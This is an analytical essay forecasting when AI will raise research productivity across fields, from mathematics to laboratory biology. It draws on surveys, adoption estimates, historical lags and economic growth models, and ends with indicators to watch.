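Social scientists who analyse existing data, as many economists do, can use coding agents right away. Those who study people directly have to recruit participants first. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of such studies. They gave it the materials from 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants in total. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, and at 0.90 in studies whose results had not been published when the model was trained.

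A model that ranks effects well could save a researcher a lot of money. If she has written twenty messages that might persuade people to get vaccinated but can afford to test only five, the model can help her choose. But a high correlation between predicted and actual effects does not show that the predicted effects were the right size, and only survey answers from 105,000 people confirmed that the predictions were good. A model may also do worse with new events or rarely studied groups, which are often the reason researchers need a survey.

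In the humanities, researchers often have no known answer to check their results against. To test Ithaca, a neural network that restores damaged Greek inscriptions, Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues hid letters from surviving texts and compared the suggested restorations with the originals (*Nature*, 2022). Ithaca alone was right 62% of the time, while historians were right 25% of the time without it and 72% with it.

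Nobody can check Ithaca's suggestions against the original letters when a stone really is broken. Historians have to judge each suggestion by the style, date and place of the inscription, and may never agree. Ithaca also depended on a digital collection of tens of thousands of inscriptions that earlier scholars had copied. Many archives have no such collection. A historian who studies unscanned court records gains little from a better model until someone photographs the pages.

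### The fields compared

Scientists' expectations are not much help in ranking the fields. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all of them had joined a programme for free access to ChatGPT, and the survey left out the social sciences and humanities.

The four conditions are a better guide. The table ranks kinds of research roughly by how soon AI is likely to produce reliable new results in them. The ranking is a judgement, and it is least certain in the middle, where a field can gain quickly from one kind of data and hardly at all from another.

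| Kind of research | Cost of checking a result | Digital share of the work | Waiting for experiments or people | Reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Very low with a Lean proof | Almost all | Almost none | Little to prove theorems, much more to explain and reward them |
| AI research in companies | Low: test the new model | Almost all | Some, while models train | Considerable, but one management can order it |
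| Social science with existing data | Low for calculations, higher for claims about causes | Most | Little | Moderate: shared data and code, new reporting rules |
| Biology with existing data | Low for a match in a database, high for its function | Most | Little until a finding needs a test | Moderate: faster ways to choose and test findings |
| Humanities with texts and archives | High: often no known answer | Varies widely | Little once texts are scanned | Large where archives are still on paper |
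| Social science with human subjects | High: often needs a new study | About half | A lot | Moderate: consent, privacy and ethics rules |
| Laboratory biology and clinical medicine | High: needs experiments or trials | Less than half | Most of the total time | Large: laboratories, hospitals and regulators |

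## When are gains in academic work likely to appear?

Mathematicians are already settling open problems faster with AI, but academics in most other fields have mainly saved time so far. The typical academic will probably save several hours a week by 2029, and output per researcher should be clearly higher by the mid-2030s. Faster progress outside mathematics and AI research will probably take until the late 2030s or the 2040s, and a visible effect on economic growth could take longer. These dates are rough judgements, and most would be far too late if AI improved itself so quickly that it outperformed every human expert within a few years.

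### Time saved on tasks

The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the respondents came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output.

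If work that used to take 40 hours now takes 33, a scientist can do 21% more in the same time. If checking takes up a quarter of the time saved, the gain falls to 15%. Both figures depend on scientists' own estimates of their time.

A reasonable threshold for this kind of gain is half of all academics saving at least four hours a week, after subtracting the time spent checking AI output. Because some weekly users save very little, this estimate assumes that the threshold is reached once 70% of academics use AI every week. In the 2026 surveys the share was 57% to 65%, but if AI users are twice as likely to respond, the true share was only 40% to 48%. Growth since 2023 implies a logistic growth rate of 0.62 to 0.73 a year, which response bias does not affect if it was equally strong in every survey. Weekly use would then reach 70% between the second half of 2027 and mid-2028. Allowing for error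 widens the range to 2027 to 2029.

### More output per researcher

Chatbots alone may not raise a field's output per researcher by 20%. If 90% of academics used them every week and each produced 15% to 21% more, the average gain would be 13% to 19%. A larger gain probably requires coding agents that can carry out whole analyses.

One way to estimate when that gain will appear is to start from current use. In early 2026, between 2.1% and 20% of academics used coding agents. If agents spread as fast as weekly AI use has, and all academics eventually adopt them, use will reach half of academics sometime between early 2028 and spring 2032. Academics will then need time to learn what agents do well and to finish projects with them. Collaboration was substantially higher three to four years after a university joined BITNET. If the delay is the same for agents, the gain would appear between 2031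 and 2036.

Historical lags give much later dates. The productivity surges from electricity and computers began 25 to 45 years after the technologies became available, depending on the starting date chosen for each. If the same lags applied after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a surge would begin between about 2048 and 2068.

The two estimates differ mainly because electricity took about forty years to reach half of factory power, whereas agents could reach half of academics by 2032. The historical estimate includes delays that academics don't face, such as waiting for an old building to wear out or for a utility to extend its power lines. But the estimate from current use leaves out most of the reorganisation. Many factory owners had rebuilt their plants by the time electricity supplied half of their power, while an academic can start using an agent without any change in her laboratory,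 journal or university.

Current use is a better guide than historical lags to when output per researcher is likely to rise, because academics can write more papers before their institutions change. The historical lags are more relevant to gains that depend on institutional changes.

### Faster progress in a field

Outside mathematics, it usually takes years to tell whether a field is progressing faster, because other researchers have to check its results and build on them. Successful statistical techniques took about four to six years to gain initial acceptance in medicine. Adding this delay to the dates for output gives 2035 to 2042 for fields that work mainly with existing data, such as much of economics. Laboratory scientists also have to run experiments, so adding five years for a project gives 2040 to 2047.

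The computational biologist Ran Blekhman argued in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) that biology is repeating the computer productivity paradox. Biologists wait 12 to 18 months after applying for a grant to receive it. They then need ethics approvals and data agreements, and may have to breed mice and wait for them to age. If reading and forming hypotheses take up only 5% of a project, speeding them up can shorten it by at most 5%.

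Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from designing a drug to getting experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system was AI for drug design. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman expects AI to transform science eventually, but only after funders, universities and journals remove similar delays.

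The survey of scientists partly supports him. Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments, over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the respondents were researchers in the United States and Britain from many fields besides biology.

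The best reply to Blekhman is that AI can help biologists choose better experiments as well as think of them sooner. This is why Agrawal, McHale and Oettl multiply the productivities of research stages instead of adding up their times. Suppose a five-year project consists of 3 months of reading, 15 months of waiting for a grant, 36 months of experiments and 6 months of writing and review. If AI made the reading instant, the project would take 57 months. If the experiments consisted of four nine-month rounds and better choices also made two of them unnecessary, it would take 39 months, without any experiment running faster.

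It is still uncertain whether AI's choices are that good. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay discusses Robin, an AI system that identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. The laboratory replaced some of the cells and materials Robin had proposed with ones that were quicker to obtain. The reader suggests testing two or three lower-ranked candidates alongside the top ones each time. If the top candidates succeed no more often than the lower-ranked ones, the ranking is not saving any experiments.

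Blekhman is therefore probably right about the next few years, when most biologists will still use AI mainly to read, write and analyse data. His argument is weaker for the 2030s. Capable's laboratory shows that an organisation can remove many delays once it sees a reason to, although a start-up, unlike a university laboratory, does not need to convince a university committee first.

### Effects on the wider economy

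AI has had no large effect on GDP so far. Economists disagree about its effect over the next few decades, partly because they make different assumptions about research.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI made 5% of the economy's tasks 11% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.55%. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote the same figure as Acemoglu's upper limit for the rise in total factor productivity over ten years. He leaves out changes to science because he thinks large ones are unlikely within that time.

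The economist Tyler Cowen objected in the Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that a ten-year estimate is misleading if many of the gains come in years 10 to 15. The dates above suggest that most fields are unlikely to progress much faster before the mid-2030s, so Acemoglu can reasonably ignore science until then, but his figure is no guide to the following decade.

Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who has a formula for research bottlenecks) gives much more weight to ideas produced by machines. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls faster growth "distinctly possible" if AI automates intelligence, but expects "weak links" to slow it. These are tasks that limit total output however well everything else goes. In research, for example, people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

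Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this argument. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3. All cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP, so infinite productivity at all of it would raise output by only about 19%. If σ were 0.5, which corresponds to Benjamin Jones's median θ of −1, the gain would be 50%.

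Their full model also lets AI automate research, so that new ideas lead to more automation and then to more ideas. If machines keep improving relative to people at the historical rate, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. But that version starts with growth of 4.2%, a jump that has not appeared in the economy so far.

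The historical rate is itself uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks past technologies had automated, a step they call "heroic". In their baseline estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that general-purpose AI will remove weak links much sooner than earlier machines did, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies bottlenecks as the main reason the two groups disagree. Past automation would be a poor guide to the effects of an AI that could take over almost any remaining task, but 30% growth also requires builders, power companies and regulators to keep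 up.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimate that American productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year, 1.7 to 2 times its average from 1948 to 2021, if all American research and development came to depend on computing as heavily as computer vision does. They studied 151 vision models and estimated that a research organisation in that field should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing. In most of science and engineering, equipment and other capital make up less than 20% of spending.

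In their model, the long-run growth rate of ideas is

n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

where n is population growth, and β, γ and θ measure how much new ideas depend on capital, researchers and existing ideas (this θ is not Benjamin Jones's). With their values of 0.4 for γ and 0.5 for θ, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the growth rate from n to 2n. Growth speeds up because investors can keep adding computers, which help researchers find ideas, which in turn make the economy rich enough to buy more computers.

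Besiroglu and colleagues assume that computing can replace researchers much more easily than tasks can replace each other in Jones and Tonetti's model. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, at 1, a value at which no input is a weak link. Their data support this value, but the data come from computer vision, where researchers can test ideas on a computer. A biologist with twenty times as much computing power still has to wait for her mouse experiments. The estimate also describes a final steady state, but not how long it would take to reach.

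A useful threshold for the economy is an extra half a percentage point of annual growth from faster science. If companies need at least five years to turn discoveries into products, the earliest date for reaching it is about 2040. A reasonable late date is 2075, when total growth rises by the same amount in Jones and Tonetti's historical case. GDP may also miss some of the benefit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than faster growth.

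### How the dates could change

| Gain | Main estimate | If agents need little retraining | If evaluation capacity stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of academics save four hours a week | 2027–2029 | 2027–2029 | 2027–2029 |
| Output per researcher up by a fifth | 2031–2036 | 2029–2033 | More manuscripts, but no more well-checked papers |
| Faster progress with existing data | 2035–2042 | 2033–2039 | Little until evaluation changes |
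| Faster progress in laboratory science | 2040–2047 | 2038–2044 | Later, with more untested or unchecked results |
| Half a point of extra economic growth | 2040–2075 | 2038–2075 | Later, and mainly from company research |

If academics can delegate a project to an agent as easily as to a capable colleague, most of the three to four years of learning becomes unnecessary. Finishing and publishing the work would still take about a year, so gains would appear two to three years earlier. They would not appear even sooner because experiments still take time to run and other researchers still need time to accept the results.

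A fixed capacity to evaluate papers would do more harm. Suppose a field writes 1,000 papers a year and its referees have time to assess 1,000 properly. If output rises by 20%, referees must either leave 200 papers unread or spend 17% less time on each. Either way, the field has no more well-checked papers than before. It would progress faster only if the best 1,000 of the 1,200 papers were better than the 1,000 it used to produce, and editors could identify those best papers.

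Judging the quality of research is getting harder now that weak research can be written fluently. Bresnahan (2026) shares this concern in *LLMs and the work of science*. Mathematicians who publish formal proofs avoid much of this problem, and companies can test a discovery by trying to use it.

Gains in laboratory science and the wider economy could also follow the historical pattern if universities and companies take as long to reorganise as factories did. The gains would then arrive between 2048 and 2068, even if almost every academic had used agents since the early 2030s.

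### Have forecasters expected too little?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had been too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

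The forecasting errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. These errors are a reason to distrust forecasts of distant dates in fields where computers can check the answers.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on the other tests.

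Todd's comparison includes only one direct forecast of diffusion. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were again too cautious, but by much less than on mathematics. Todd expected 12% by 2027. The FRED Blog's similar measure of work hours would have to nearly double from its spring 2026 level to reach that. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

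Revenue is weaker evidence of diffusion than it seems, because it also grows when a company spends ten times as much on agents for the programmers who already use them. Forecasters' errors about capability should carry over to forecasts of adoption only where capability limits use. Better agents are easier to delegate to, so these errors are a reason to expect academics to adopt agents nearer 2028 than 2032, but they are little help in predicting how soon a funder will shorten its grant cycle.

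### Signs to watch

The thresholds below are judgements. The thresholds for agents are based on the adoption estimate above, which implies that 6% to 49% of academics will be using agents by the end of 2027.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier dates if | Later dates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics who regularly use coding agents | 2–20%, early 2026 | Over 50% by end of 2027 | Under 6% by end of 2027 |
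| US work hours in which generative AI assists | 6.3%, spring 2026 | Over 12% by end of 2027 | Under 8% by end of 2027 |
| Scientists with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses | 41%, 2026 | The share falls as AI use rises | The share passes half |
| Wait for a biomedical grant, from application to award | 12–18 months | Under 6 months by 2030 | No change by 2030 |
| Equipment and software as a share of US academic research spending | About 4% | Over 10% by 2030 | Still about 4% in 2030 |

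The last measure tests Besiroglu and colleagues' assumption. It should include cloud services and subscriptions to AI models, because universities may rent computing power instead of buying it.

Paper counts would be a poor measure of these gains. In a later essay, *What is biology research for?* (2026), Blekhman says that AI has broken the main proxy for evaluating science. Independent teams could instead repeat a random sample of new results each year, and laboratories could report the success rate of experiments that AI ranked highly. If both success rates rose while output grew, faster progress would be likely even before universities changed hiring or funders changed how they award grants.
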